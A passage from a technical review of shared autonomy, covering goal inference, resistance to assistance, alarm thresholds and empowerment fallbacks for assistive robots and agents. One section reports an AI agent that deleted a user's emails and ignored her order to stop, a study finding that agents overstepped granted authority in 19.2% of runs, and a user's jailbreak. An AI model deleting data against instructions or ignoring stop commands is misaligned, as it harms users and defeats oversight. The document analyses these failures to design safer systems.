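*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), which preceded the SARI study, also shows the Bayesian method failing at the unlisted drawer. The notepad and the drawer were both in front of the arm, so the robot's help at first moved the arm in a useful direction. The deadlock began only when the person turned towards the drawer. The same person could open the drawer without help. This is a single illustration, so it does not show how often such deadlocks occur.

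The robot treated the person's resistance as further evidence for the notepad, so it had no reason to give way. Suppose the notepad and the tape, the two goals on the robot's list, are in opposite directions from the arm, and the drawer is at 45 degrees to the notepad. If the utility of a push is the cosine of its angle to the goal and β is 2, each push towards the drawer makes the notepad about 17 times as likely relative to the tape, so continued pushing only makes the robot more certain that the goal is the notepad.

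The blending rule makes it hard for a person to override the robot by pushing harder. The combined command is the robot's command multiplied by its share of control, plus the person's command multiplied by the remaining share. If the robot's share is 0.8, the person's opposing command has to be four times as large as the robot's just to cancel it, which a joystick may not allow.

In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) found a case where a person may not be able to express resistance at all. A joystick has fewer directions than a robot arm, so they trained a neural network to translate joystick input into arm movements, and the translation depends on the robot's confidence. In their simulation, two coffee cups sit in front of the arm, and pressing left or right initially chooses between them. Once the robot is confident about a cup, the same presses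 choose whether to grasp it from the top or the side.

Simulated people deliberately moved towards one cup, then changed their minds partway through. If they did so late enough, they could not get away from the first cup, because the joystick no longer had any input that meant "go to the other one". The robot also updates its belief about the goal from the movement it translates the joystick input into, not from the raw input, so it interprets the attempt to leave as a preference about how to grasp the wrong cup.

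The robot's pull made escape harder because, in their method, it grows in proportion to the arm's distance from the likely goal, while the person's input has a maximum size. If the robot is certain and the two commands have equal weight, the arm stops where its distance from the wrong cup equals the size of the person's command. If the right cup is further than that from the wrong one, the person cannot reach it until the robot's belief changes.

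Jeon and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the network during training for high entropy over goals, so that in every situation some joystick input would move the arm towards each goal. Simulated people could then switch cups. But the reward covers only goals on the robot's list, and both cups were on it. A person who wanted something not on the list would have no guarantee that any input would move the arm towards it.

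### People who give way

A person may also stop resisting because the robot has worn them down or persuaded them. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* with 51 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to two bottles on a table. Each participant said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then set the robot to prefer the other one. One version of the robot followed the person's choice, and a second always went to its own. The third estimated how willing the person was to adapt, then pressed for its own choice if they seemed willing and gave in if they insisted.

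With the third robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's bottle in at least one of three trials, and nine did so in the last trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. With the robot that followed them, two of 17 people switched.

Going along with the robot is therefore weak evidence that it had the right goal. Suppose everyone who wants the robot's goal goes along, and so do 56% of those who want something else, as nine of 16 did in the last trial. Going along then multiplies the odds that the goal is right by only about 1.8. In the running example, with β = 2, one step east multiplies the odds of A against B by about 55. An assistant that treated a step east under pressure like any other step east would become far too confident in A.

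The 56% figure may be too high for a person with a strong need. The participants had little reason to care which bottle came first, and the researchers had told them that the robot had a mind of its own. Someone who wants to open a drawer would probably resist longer if the robot tried to pick up a notepad instead.

Trust ratings would not reveal the problem either. People trusted the third robot significantly more than the one that ignored them (p = .010), and not significantly less than the one that followed them. Nikolaidis and colleagues intended this, since their robot's goal was the better bottle and it was supposed to lead people to it without losing their trust. An assistant with a wrong goal could use the same method to lead people to the wrong choice, and they might still rate it highly.

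To avoid mistaking compliance for agreement, an assistant can give more weight to what the person did before it intervened. It should also exclude its own actions from the evidence. Jonnavittula and Losey infer the task from the person's commands and the arm's positions, leaving out the robot's commands so that the robot's actions don't reinforce its belief about the person's goal. This removes only part of the robot's influence, because the robot helped move the arm to those positions.

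### Silence and lack of progress

People also stop giving input when things are going well. In Jonnavittula and Losey's study, the robot learned to reach a cup and open a drawer from participants' earlier attempts. One participant said that by the end the robot moved in the right direction without their help. The researchers warn that people may come to rely entirely on the robot, which their method does not account for. When an assistant receives no input, it may be doing what the person wants, or the person may have given up.

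The person waiting beside the covered goal in Du and colleagues' gridworld is a clear case of the second kind. In the running example, waiting would change the goal posterior no more than steps north do. If staying put is a fifth action with utility 0, its probability at β = 2 is 9.5% whether the goal is A or B.

The assistant can learn from the waiting if it adds a hypothesis that the person is stuck. Suppose a stuck person waits 90% of the time and the assistant initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1%. Each wait is about 9.5 times as likely for a stuck person as for someone heading for A. After three waits, the probability that the person is stuck rises to about 90%.

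That calculation treats each wait as separate evidence, but a person who pauses to rest or answer the phone will stay put for many steps. It would be safer to treat the whole pause as one event and compare its length with the person's usual pauses. It also matters where the person stops. Someone who stops at A may have arrived, but someone who stops where there is no listed goal has either stopped for another reason or wants something the assistant does not know about.

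When an assistant clears the way for a person, progress means the person's own movement. In shared autonomy, the robot can keep moving without any input, so its progress towards the inferred goal doesn't show that the goal is right. The robot could test what the person's silence means by briefly lowering its share of control. A person who is content may let the robot slow down or push it along the same path, while a person who had given up may take the chance to steer elsewhere. None of these studies tried such a test, and it would briefly delay a satisfied person.

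### Corrections to software assistants

Users correct software assistants by sending messages, cancelling actions and undoing edits. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, divides user pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. In a rejection, they undo or refuse the agent's work, and in a failure report, they say the result is broken.

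A failure report is the weakest evidence of a misread goal, because an agent can understand a request and still write faulty code. A rejection is stronger evidence, but the user may have rejected the method rather than the goal. A correction that changes what the agent should be working on is the closest equivalent to a push that the robot's features cannot explain.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, uses a language model to label each message as corrected, interrupted, redirected or none. The label depends on what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, not on tone alone. A question counts as a correction if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made or mentions a case the agent missed. If the person adds information the agent could not have had, the label is "none", whereas *SWE-chat* counts supplying missing information as pushback.

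Each definition has a drawback for detecting a missing goal. New information may show that the agent's list of possible goals was too short, and *SWE-WhatIf*'s definition would miss this. But people often add details to a request that the agent has understood correctly, and counting these as pushback would cause false alarms.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without approving each step. New users tend to approve actions one at a time, so they can refuse a bad step before the agent takes it. An assistant should therefore compare interruptions with the person's own usual rate, as with β, and count refused actions too.

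Even a fairly accurate classifier would raise many false alarms at these rates. Suppose it detects 90% of real pushback and wrongly labels 5% of other messages as pushback. If 9% of messages contain real pushback, 64% of the messages it flags will be real pushback. If only 5% do, the figure falls to 49%. One flagged message is not enough reason to abandon an inferred goal, but several in a row might be.

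*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback in users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. The paper reports mixed results from using this feedback to improve a language model. Approval can also be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a user responded positively after using a jailbreak to get around the model's safety rules.

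*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without the user's criticism. The answers revised with feedback consistently did better, for example by 54.7% to 48.5% with GPT-OSS. This suggests that users notice problems a model does not find by rereading its own answer. An assistant should therefore not dismiss a complaint just because it finds nothing wrong itself.

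The recorded sessions could eventually provide calibration data like Bobu and colleagues' labelled pushes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, each with the user's prompts, the agent's replies and its actions in order. But Bobu and colleagues knew what each person was trying to correct because they had given the instructions. In a recorded session, someone has to work out afterwards whether the agent misread the goal or merely did the work badly.

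Software can also repeat a mistake after a correction, like the robot that keeps pulling towards the notepad. In one *SWE-chat* session, which scored 10 out of 100 for success, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections, without checking its assumptions. Counting corrections about the same thing could have prompted the agent to stop and reconsider what the user meant.

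In a more serious case, an agent continued after its user told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email account on 23 February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

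The agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply does not fit well with the explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, but a language model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

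SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2% of the time. That figure covers every kind of overstepping, not only ignored stop commands.

Yue had stated her goal clearly, but once the agent lost the instruction, better goal inference would not have helped. Her order to stop was just another message to the agent that was already making the mistake. This supports Carey's argument for a separate shutdown module. The software that runs an agent should carry out a stop command directly, before any model interprets it. After the assistant has stopped, it can consider what the command implies about the person's goal without doing further damage.

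## Setting the threshold: false alarms, delay and wrong help in the meantime

Evidence of a missing goal builds up over several moves, but the goal posterior rises over the same moves, so the assistant may commit to a wrong goal before the alarm. If it does, the person gets wrong help until the alarm comes. A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier but causes more false alarms.

### The race in the example

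For the person who walks north, north, north, east, the assistant can compare two explanations: that they are heading for A with β = 2, and that they are moving at random. After each move, it multiplies a running ratio R, which starts at 1, by

P(move | random) / P(move | A, β = 2)

A step north multiplies R by 2.38, which adds 0.868 to its natural logarithm. A step east multiplies R by 0.32, which subtracts 1.132.

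| Move | Step | R | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 2.4 | 50% |
| 2 | North | 5.7 | 50% |
| 3 | North | 13.5 | 50% |
| 4 | East | 4.4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | North | 10.4 | 98.2% |
| 6 | North | 24.7 | 98.2% |
| 7 | North | 58.7 | 98.2% |
| 8 | East | 18.9 | 99.97% |
| 9 | North | 45.1 | 99.97% |
| 10 | North | 107.3 | 99.97% |

This is a sequential likelihood-ratio test, which Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The observer updates the likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

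The upper threshold limits false alarms. If the person really is heading for A with β = 2, then by Ville's inequality the chance that R ever reaches a threshold c is at most 1/c, however long the assistant watches. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains this as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against A at the odds that A implies. If A is correct, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20.

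An assistant that commits once its belief reaches 95% commits to A at move 4. With a threshold of 20, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, the test raises the alarm at move 6, two moves after the assistant commits. With a threshold of 100, which lowers that limit to 1%, it raises the alarm at move 10, six moves after the assistant commits.

The order of the steps matters too. If the person started the same pattern with the step east, the assistant would commit at move 1, and with a threshold of 20, the alarm would not go off until move 11.

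Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that when the rival hypothesis is true, the expected delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average gain in log R per observation. The same division gives a rough guide for the person walking north, even though they aren't moving at random. Their average gain is 0.368 per move, so raising the threshold from 20 to 100 adds about four moves to the delay.

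The limit of 1/c is often much higher than the real false-alarm rate. In this example, a person heading for A with β = 2 has about a 2% chance of ever pushing R to 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes how to calculate a lower threshold that still meets the target when the assistant needs the guarantee only up to a fixed number of observations. Over the first 12 moves, a threshold of 13 gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. The alarm then comes at move 3, one move before the assistant commits. But the assistant has to fix the number of moves in advance, since the guarantee may fail if it keeps watching beyond that number.

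A rule based on a posterior probability lacks the same protection. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that repeated checking can raise the false-alarm rate, so researchers who monitor a trial with a 95% posterior threshold have to calibrate the rule by simulation for each design.

### A person noisier than the test assumes

The 5% guarantee assumes that a person heading for A acts with β = 2. It fails for someone like the shaky person from earlier, whose β was about 0.79 and who has a 38% chance of pushing R to 20 within eight moves. Anyone with a β below about 0.93 makes so little progress that R tends to rise, so they will set off a false alarm if the test runs long enough. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, because a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal might appear to be doing something new.

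The assistant can instead calculate R for every β the person might plausibly have, and raise the alarm only if the smallest ratio passes the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues define the evidence against a whole set of hypotheses this way. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets up a similar test for software that relies on a model of its environment, which raises an alarm when the real environment lies outside a set of models.

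If the assistant allows any β of 0.79 or more, the 5% guarantee covers the shaky person, but the test no longer detects the person walking north. A with a β of 0.79 explains that person's pattern better than random movement does, so the smallest ratio never gets near 20.

Random movement is a weak rival because this person isn't moving at random. The assistant could instead use a rival that gives half its weight to a person heading north with β = 2 and half to one heading south. Each step north is 3.6 times as likely for someone heading north as for someone heading for A or B with β = 0.79. After three steps the ratio is about 47, or 23.6 once the assistant halves it, because heading north has only half the rival's weight. The alarm comes at move 3, before the assistant commits, and the 5% limit holds for anyone heading for A or B with a β of at least 0.79.

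A better rival hypothesis therefore helps more here than a small change in the threshold, but the rival has to predict moves like the ones the person is making. Someone who alternates north and east would never set off this alarm, because A still explains their moves better than a goal to the north or south does.

### When the goal changes midway

If a person heads for A and then changes their mind, their early steps count as evidence for A, and later steps must outweigh that evidence before the test can raise the alarm. Suppose the person takes five steps east and then starts the pattern of three steps north and one east. Log R is −5.66 at the moment of the change, and with a threshold of 20, the test would not raise the alarm until 22 moves later.

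The usual remedy is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954 for quality control, according to EPFL. It resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1:

Rₙ = max(Rₙ₋₁, 1) × P(move n | random) / P(move n | A, β = 2)

With this rule, the five steps east leave no credit, and the alarm comes six moves after the change.

The resets weaken the guarantee because a CUSUM can raise a false alarm after each restart, and over a long enough period it will. Designers therefore control the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that a threshold of c keeps this average at c or more, even when observations depend on one another. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 moves, which is too few for an assistant that works with someone all day. In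 the example, a threshold of 1,000 would raise the alarm 15 moves after the change.

Shin and colleagues also show that the test does not need a detailed model of the data. They tracked the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the margin averaged −1 or worse before the change and more than 1 afterwards, and that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, the test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. An assistant could test whether someone's average progress has fallen below their usual level in the same way, without assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann model.

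### What wrong help costs people

The right threshold depends on how much harm the assistant does before the alarm. The best-known comparison comes from *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013). *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes the experiment in detail.

Eight students used their own arm movements to guide a robot arm to one of two objects on a table. The person's goal was always the farther object. In half the trials, the researchers gave the robot the goal. In the other half, the robot predicted that the goal was whichever object was closer, so it headed for the wrong one until the person got nearer to the right one. The goal was either within easy reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed.

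Each person tried two styles of help. With timid help, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence, up to a maximum below full control. With aggressive help, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Confidence rose as the person's arm position got closer to the predicted object, so it could be high even when the prediction was wrong.

| | Robot's prediction right | Robot's prediction wrong |
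|---|---|---|
| Easy task | About equally fast | Timid help faster |
| Hard task | Aggressive help faster, for every person | Timid help faster |

The average task took about 28 seconds. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, more than the 22.9 seconds that a hard task added. Across all trials, half of which had a wrong prediction, people took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases.

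People mostly preferred the mode that was faster (r = .66), although some disliked wrong help more than the lost time would explain. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), a shorter report on the same experiment, adds that after seeing the robot make a mistake, people did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

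The 16% figure is a rough estimate because the experiment had only eight participants. It may also make aggressive help look better than it would be when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list. The right object was always one of the robot's two candidates, so participants could correct a wrong prediction by getting closer to that object. Someone with an unlisted goal can't correct the robot this way.

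### Choosing a threshold from costs

Polson and colleagues give the standard formula for turning costs into a threshold. Ville's inequality limits false alarms at any threshold but does not determine which one is best. To minimise the expected cost, the assistant should raise the alarm when R reaches

c = (P(goal listed) / P(goal missing)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed alarm)

If the person's goal is missing in 5% of tasks, the first fraction is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the two errors are also equally bad, the threshold is 19, and the alarm comes at move 6.

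Dragan and colleagues' estimate implies a lower threshold. If aggressive help breaks even when it is wrong 16% of the time, each wrong case must lose about 5.25 times as much as a right case gains (0.84/0.16). Dividing 19 by 5.25 gives a threshold of 3.6, which R passes at move 2. The guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate rises to 28%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant more timid for a while, but less so if it stops goal-directed help for the rest of the task.

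A designer can also add up the losses step by step. After a false alarm, the person loses help on each step until goal-directed help returns. After a missed alarm, wrong help does harm on each remaining step and may also do irreversible damage. Suppose 20 steps remain, lost help wastes one second per step and wrong help wastes three. The totals are 20 seconds for a false alarm and 60 for a missed one, so the threshold is 19 × 20/60, or 6.3, and the alarm comes at move 3.

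Suppose the assistant is about to do something that would take ten minutes to fix if A is the wrong goal. The threshold for that action is 19 × 20/660, or about 0.58. Since R starts at 1, the assistant should not take the action until the person's moves have supported A. The same assistant can therefore need a lower threshold for some actions than for others.

The formula treats each decision as final, although the assistant can wait for another move. It also needs an estimate of how often goals are missing, which a designer may not have. If the true figure were 1% instead of 5%, every threshold above would be about five times higher.

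Experiments with other kinds of monitor show why a false-alarm rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates failure monitors for autonomous robots. It estimates from points along a run whether an intervention would still succeed, since even a correct alarm has little value once the robot can no longer recover. One monitor counted the steps since the robot last made progress. When tuned to a nominal 5% operating point, it did worse than never intervening, by the equivalent of 0.0835 extra resets per completed task.

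*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for software agents. At a strict threshold, a monitor for repetitive behaviour raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic resets and the looser one for alerting a person. The share of correct alarms would probably be lower for an assistant whose users rarely have unlisted goals, because there would be fewer real problems to find.

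### Caps, delays and combined evidence

A designer can also reduce the harm done before the alarm goes off, most simply by capping the robot's share of control, as in the timid mode. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested how well people cope with a robot that pulls the wrong way. Thirty people in a public space used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets while the "assistance" steered towards three arbitrary points away from the cups.

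With the robot's share at 0.5, people picked up a cup in 35% of 120 trials. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once in four trials then did more trials with the robot's share at 0.2. They succeeded in 61 of 64 (95%), compared with at most 25% before. The five people who had succeeded at least three times continued with the share at 0.8, and their success rate fell to 50%.

The researchers also halved the robot's speed when they lowered its share, and increased the speed by half when they raised the share. People had some practice by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cap from the effects of speed and practice. Still, lowering the cap and lowering the speed both made wrong help easier to overcome. A low cap also limits correct help on hard tasks, where everyone in Dragan and colleagues' experiment was faster with aggressive help.

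Capping the posterior instead limits how much harm the assistant will risk. If it never assigns A a probability above 90%, it should act only when the possible harm is less than nine times the benefit. With a posterior of 99.97%, it would accept harm more than 3,000 times the benefit. The cap only works if the remaining 10% stands for an unlisted goal that the action might harm. If the assistant assigns that 10% to B, and the action is harmless to someone heading for B, the cap changes nothing. The cap also has to be below the level at which the assistant commits, and in the 2026 system of Fu and colleagues it is not.

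For actions that nobody can undo, Wald's lower threshold is a better safeguard than a fixed delay. The assistant could wait until R falls to 1/20, when the observed moves are 20 times as likely if the person is heading for A as if they are moving at random. Three steps straight towards A are enough. Someone moving at random has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching this threshold, and the person walking north never reaches it, even if they start with a step east. The assistant still needs to be cautious, because someone heading for a goal directly beyond A would also reach the threshold.

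Other evidence can trigger the alarm earlier. Suppose the person walking north also pushes the assistant by move 3, and such pushes are four times as likely when the goal is missing. Multiplying the two ratios gives 13.5 × 4 = 54, which exceeds a threshold of 20, so the alarm goes off before the assistant commits.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second one measures what the push adds to the evidence already counted. *E-values* (2019) requires that, when the person's goal is listed, each new ratio have an expected value of at most 1, given the earlier ones. A low β and a failed predictive check both come from the same steps north, so they do not meet this condition. If the assistant counted the first eight moves twice, R would rise from 18.9 to about 358 without any new evidence.

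When the assistant cannot tell how much two signals overlap, it can average their ratios. Polson and colleagues show that an average chosen in advance keeps the guarantee. But averaging is slower, since the average of 13.5 and 4 is 8.75.

Frequent sampling creates the same problem within a single signal. If a person holds a joystick north for one second and the assistant records 20 separate steps north, R rises above 30 million. The assistant should count one decision roughly once, so it could wait for a change in direction or model how long people usually hold the stick.

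### How help changes the evidence

Once the assistant starts helping, it changes the behaviour it is testing. Bobu and colleagues assume that people do not reason about how their actions and the robot's affect each other, but Aronson and Short found that people take the assistance into account.

In another experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles. When the computer's share of control was 0.5, many aimed in a general direction and left the fine adjustments to the computer. When the computer had full control of the movement and used their input only to infer the target, ten people said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they gave very little input. They still popped more bubbles than in the other conditions. A test for random movement would probably raise false alarms for these people, even though the help was working.

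Wrong help can strengthen or weaken the evidence that the robot is wrong. If the robot pulls east and the person wants to go straight north, they have to steer north-west. Each step west multiplies R by 17.6, so resisting makes the alarm go off sooner, but it also moves the goal posterior towards B, which is just as wrong. Other people follow the robot instead. Dragan and colleagues describe participants who copied the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they were not in control. Their input would look like strong support for the robot's prediction.

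People may also change their movements to make their goal clearer. In a second experiment by Dragan and colleagues, four people learned to exaggerate their path to the left or right so that the robot could tell two objects apart. Their average score for how clearly they indicated the goal, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.27. With four other people and a simulated robot that moved like a human arm, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. These detours make a listed goal easier to identify, but because the path is less direct, a test for misfit could wrongly signal that the goal is missing from the list.

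To account for this, the assistant should predict how someone heading for A would act while receiving its current level of help. Ville's inequality still applies if these predictions depend on the assistant's past actions, as long as the predictions are correct. In practice, the assistant needs a separate baseline β for each level of help, and a period after each change of level when it does not raise an alarm. Some of Aronson and Short's participants first moved the arm around to learn how it responded. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* waits for 10% of the average run length before it can intervene.

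The assistant's help can also delay the alarm. In the example, the alarm at move 6 depends on two steps north that the person takes after the assistant has committed to A. If the help turned one of them into a step east, R at move 6 would be 3.3 instead of 24.7, and the alarm would not come until move 11.

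## Falling back on empowerment, and the alternatives

An assistant that has evidence against every goal it has listed for the person can return control, ask a question, look for an action that would help with many goals, or try to increase the person's empowerment. The best choice depends mainly on what is stopping the person and whether the assistant shares their controls.

### Returning control, asking and helping with many goals

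Returning control suits shared autonomy, where the person can often finish the task alone once the robot stops pulling the wrong way. Zurek and colleagues' robot returns control when β is low for every known goal. But returning control doesn't help a person who needs a block moved, because the assistant never controlled their movements. In the gridworld, an assistant that covered the goal and then stopped acting would leave the person waiting.

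If the person can give orders, the assistant can fall back on obeying them, and the person can order it to move the block. Milli and colleagues use this fallback when their robot's model fails its test. They also prove that if the model is accurate, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. A model that is missing the person's goal breaks the proof's assumption of accuracy, so obedience has less of a disadvantage in exactly the cases where the assistant would use it. But many people steering with a joystick have no way to give such an order.

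Asking works if the person can answer easily. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a kitchen robot helping someone who wants a quick Italian dinner. After the person puts pasta in the pot, the robot still cannot tell which dish they are making, so it asks whether they want red or white sauce. The system made significantly fewer mistakes than the baselines. But the robot asks because it is unsure which of several dishes the person is making, so it would have no reason to ask if it were certain of the wrong one. Someone making a pasta salad would also have to reject both answers. An assistant that suspects the person's goal is not among those it is considering should ask an open question, such as what the person is trying to do.

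The assistant can also choose the action with the greatest expected benefit across all the listed goals, which works well when many goals share a step. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper for simulated apartments that does this. The helper watches someone start a chore, guesses 20 possible goals and predicts a plan for each. It then scores each subgoal by multiplying the share of guesses that include it by the number of steps the helper would save, and subtracting penalties for effort and disturbing the home. Before penalties, a subgoal that appears in 15 of the 20 guesses and saves eight steps scores 6, while one that appears in five and saves 20 steps scores 5. If the helper knows that someone needs plates but not which table they are setting, it hands over the plates.

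In 100 test tasks with a simulated person, NOPA saved more time than any of the baselines. One baseline, which Puig and colleagues call "Empowerment", saved little time. It ignored the person's actions, sampled goals evenly and helped with the most common subgoal. The tasks had 661 possible goals in total. This baseline did not calculate empowerment as defined here, but its poor result still suggests that help that suits the average goal may do little for the one the person has.

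Helping with many goals at once can also fail when the person's real goal isn't among them. If goal A is to the east and goal B is to the west, a robot that takes a weighted average of its commands for the two, as in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, can move east, move west or stay still, but no choice of weights will make it move north. Handing over plates could help with an unlisted goal too, but only if that goal involves plates.

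NOPA does produce a signal that could trigger a different response. NOPA discards a guess when the person does something the predicted plan does not include. If it runs out of guesses, it draws 20 more from the same neural network, which can only combine a fixed set of objects and places. Repeatedly running out would be a reason to suspect that the person wants something the network cannot propose.

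### A switching rule

Increasing empowerment is most useful when something in the environment is blocking the person and they cannot say what they want. The assistant then needs a rule for when to do it. The following rule is a design sketch that nobody appears to have tested. It scores each action x that the assistant could take:

score(x) = (1 − m) Σ P(g) V(x, g) + m E(x)

V(x, g) is how much the action helps with goal g, and E(x) is how much it increases the person's empowerment. Steps saved and bits of empowerment have no common unit, so the rule scales both from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best action available. The weight m is the estimated probability that no known goal explains the person:

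m = πL₀ / [πL₀ + (1 − π)L₁]

Here π is the share of tasks in which the person's goal is missing from the list, L₀ is the likelihood of their moves if it is missing, and L₁ is the average likelihood of their moves over the listed goals, weighted by the goals' starting probabilities. The weight m grows as the listed goals fail to explain the person's moves, whereas Du and colleagues use a constant weight.

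Suppose A is far to the east, B is far to the west, β is 2 and π is 5%. The assistant models a person with a missing goal as moving at random. The person's real goal is one square east and three squares north. They first step east, which makes the assistant 98.2% certain of A. The assistant then clears the way to A by pushing a block onto the square the person is heading for. Its empowerment calculation covers only two steps ahead, so it does not count that square yet.

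The person takes two steps north and waits beside the block. They can now wait or step east, south or west. If waiting has a utility of 0, like the step north that it replaces, each wait changes m as much as a step north would. From the first step north onwards, the assistant can either continue clearing the way to A, which doesn't help the person reach B or increase empowerment, or uncover the square, which increases empowerment but doesn't help the person reach A or B.

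| Person's move | Posterior for A | m | Assistant's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 98.2% | 3% | Clears the way to A and covers the square |
| North | 98.2% | 7% | Continues clearing the way to A |
| North | 98.2% | 16% | Continues clearing the way to A |
| Wait | 98.2% | 31% | Continues clearing the way to A |
| Wait | 98.2% | 52% | Uncovers the square |

After the second wait, clearing the way to A scores 0.47 and uncovering the square scores 0.52. The assistant moves the block, and the person reaches the goal two moves later than they would have without it.

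An assistant that used entropy as the weight on empowerment would never uncover the square. The entropy of the posterior is 0.13 bits after the first step and stays there however long the person waits. With that weight, clearing the way to A would always score higher, at 0.85 to 0.13.

Even a small m can prevent harm by breaking ties. If the assistant had looked three steps ahead after the first move, the 3% weight would have made it push the block out of the person's reach, as long as another square was just as good for A.

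The rule depends on the estimate of π. If the designer had set it to 1% instead of 5%, the person would have had to wait four times instead of twice. The rule is also limited by the evidence behind m. For someone heading to a goal directly beyond A, m would stay low until they passed A. Someone heading for A who stopped to answer the phone might trigger the switch, but would lose only a few turns of help.

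No published system appears to fall back on empowerment when it finds evidence of a missing goal. The closest is the robot of Milli and colleagues, which falls back on obedience. NOPA moves between general and specific help, but it does so based on how far its own guesses agree. The evidence for the fallback therefore comes from studies that used empowerment without first detecting a missing goal.

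### A copilot for Lunar Lander

Du and colleagues tested empowerment with people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at a site marked by two flags. The game is hard because the craft is unstable and the player must react quickly. A copilot program could override the player's input. It could not observe the landing site, but it had the player's last 20 inputs.

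The researchers trained two copilots by reinforcement learning. Both received a reward for landing at the site, and one also received a bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow for live play, so the researchers used a proxy. From each state, they simulated 10 random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the craft's final positions.

Twenty people practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it (p < .0001). With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus made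 the craft steadier but took away some sideways control.

Tests with simulated pilots suggest that the bonus helps some pilots more than others. A pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed in 30.7% of games with the bonus and 8.5% without it. A pilot that often repeated its last action did about equally well with or without the bonus.

Of the bonus weights tested, from 0.00001 to 10, 0.001 gave the best results. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft can reach far more positions from the air than from the ground, so a copilot trained mainly to preserve options has a reason not to land.

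This is a problem for the switching rule, in which the weight on empowerment can approach 1. The study supports adding a small empowerment bonus to a reward for completing the task, but a copilot rewarded almost entirely by the bonus might prevent the person from finishing. In shared autonomy, it would be safer for the robot to give up its share of control as m rises. It could keep the empowerment fallback for actions that don't affect the person's controls, such as moving an obstacle. The study also did not test recovery from a wrong goal, since neither copilot had a list of goals.

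### Learning to empower people in larger tasks

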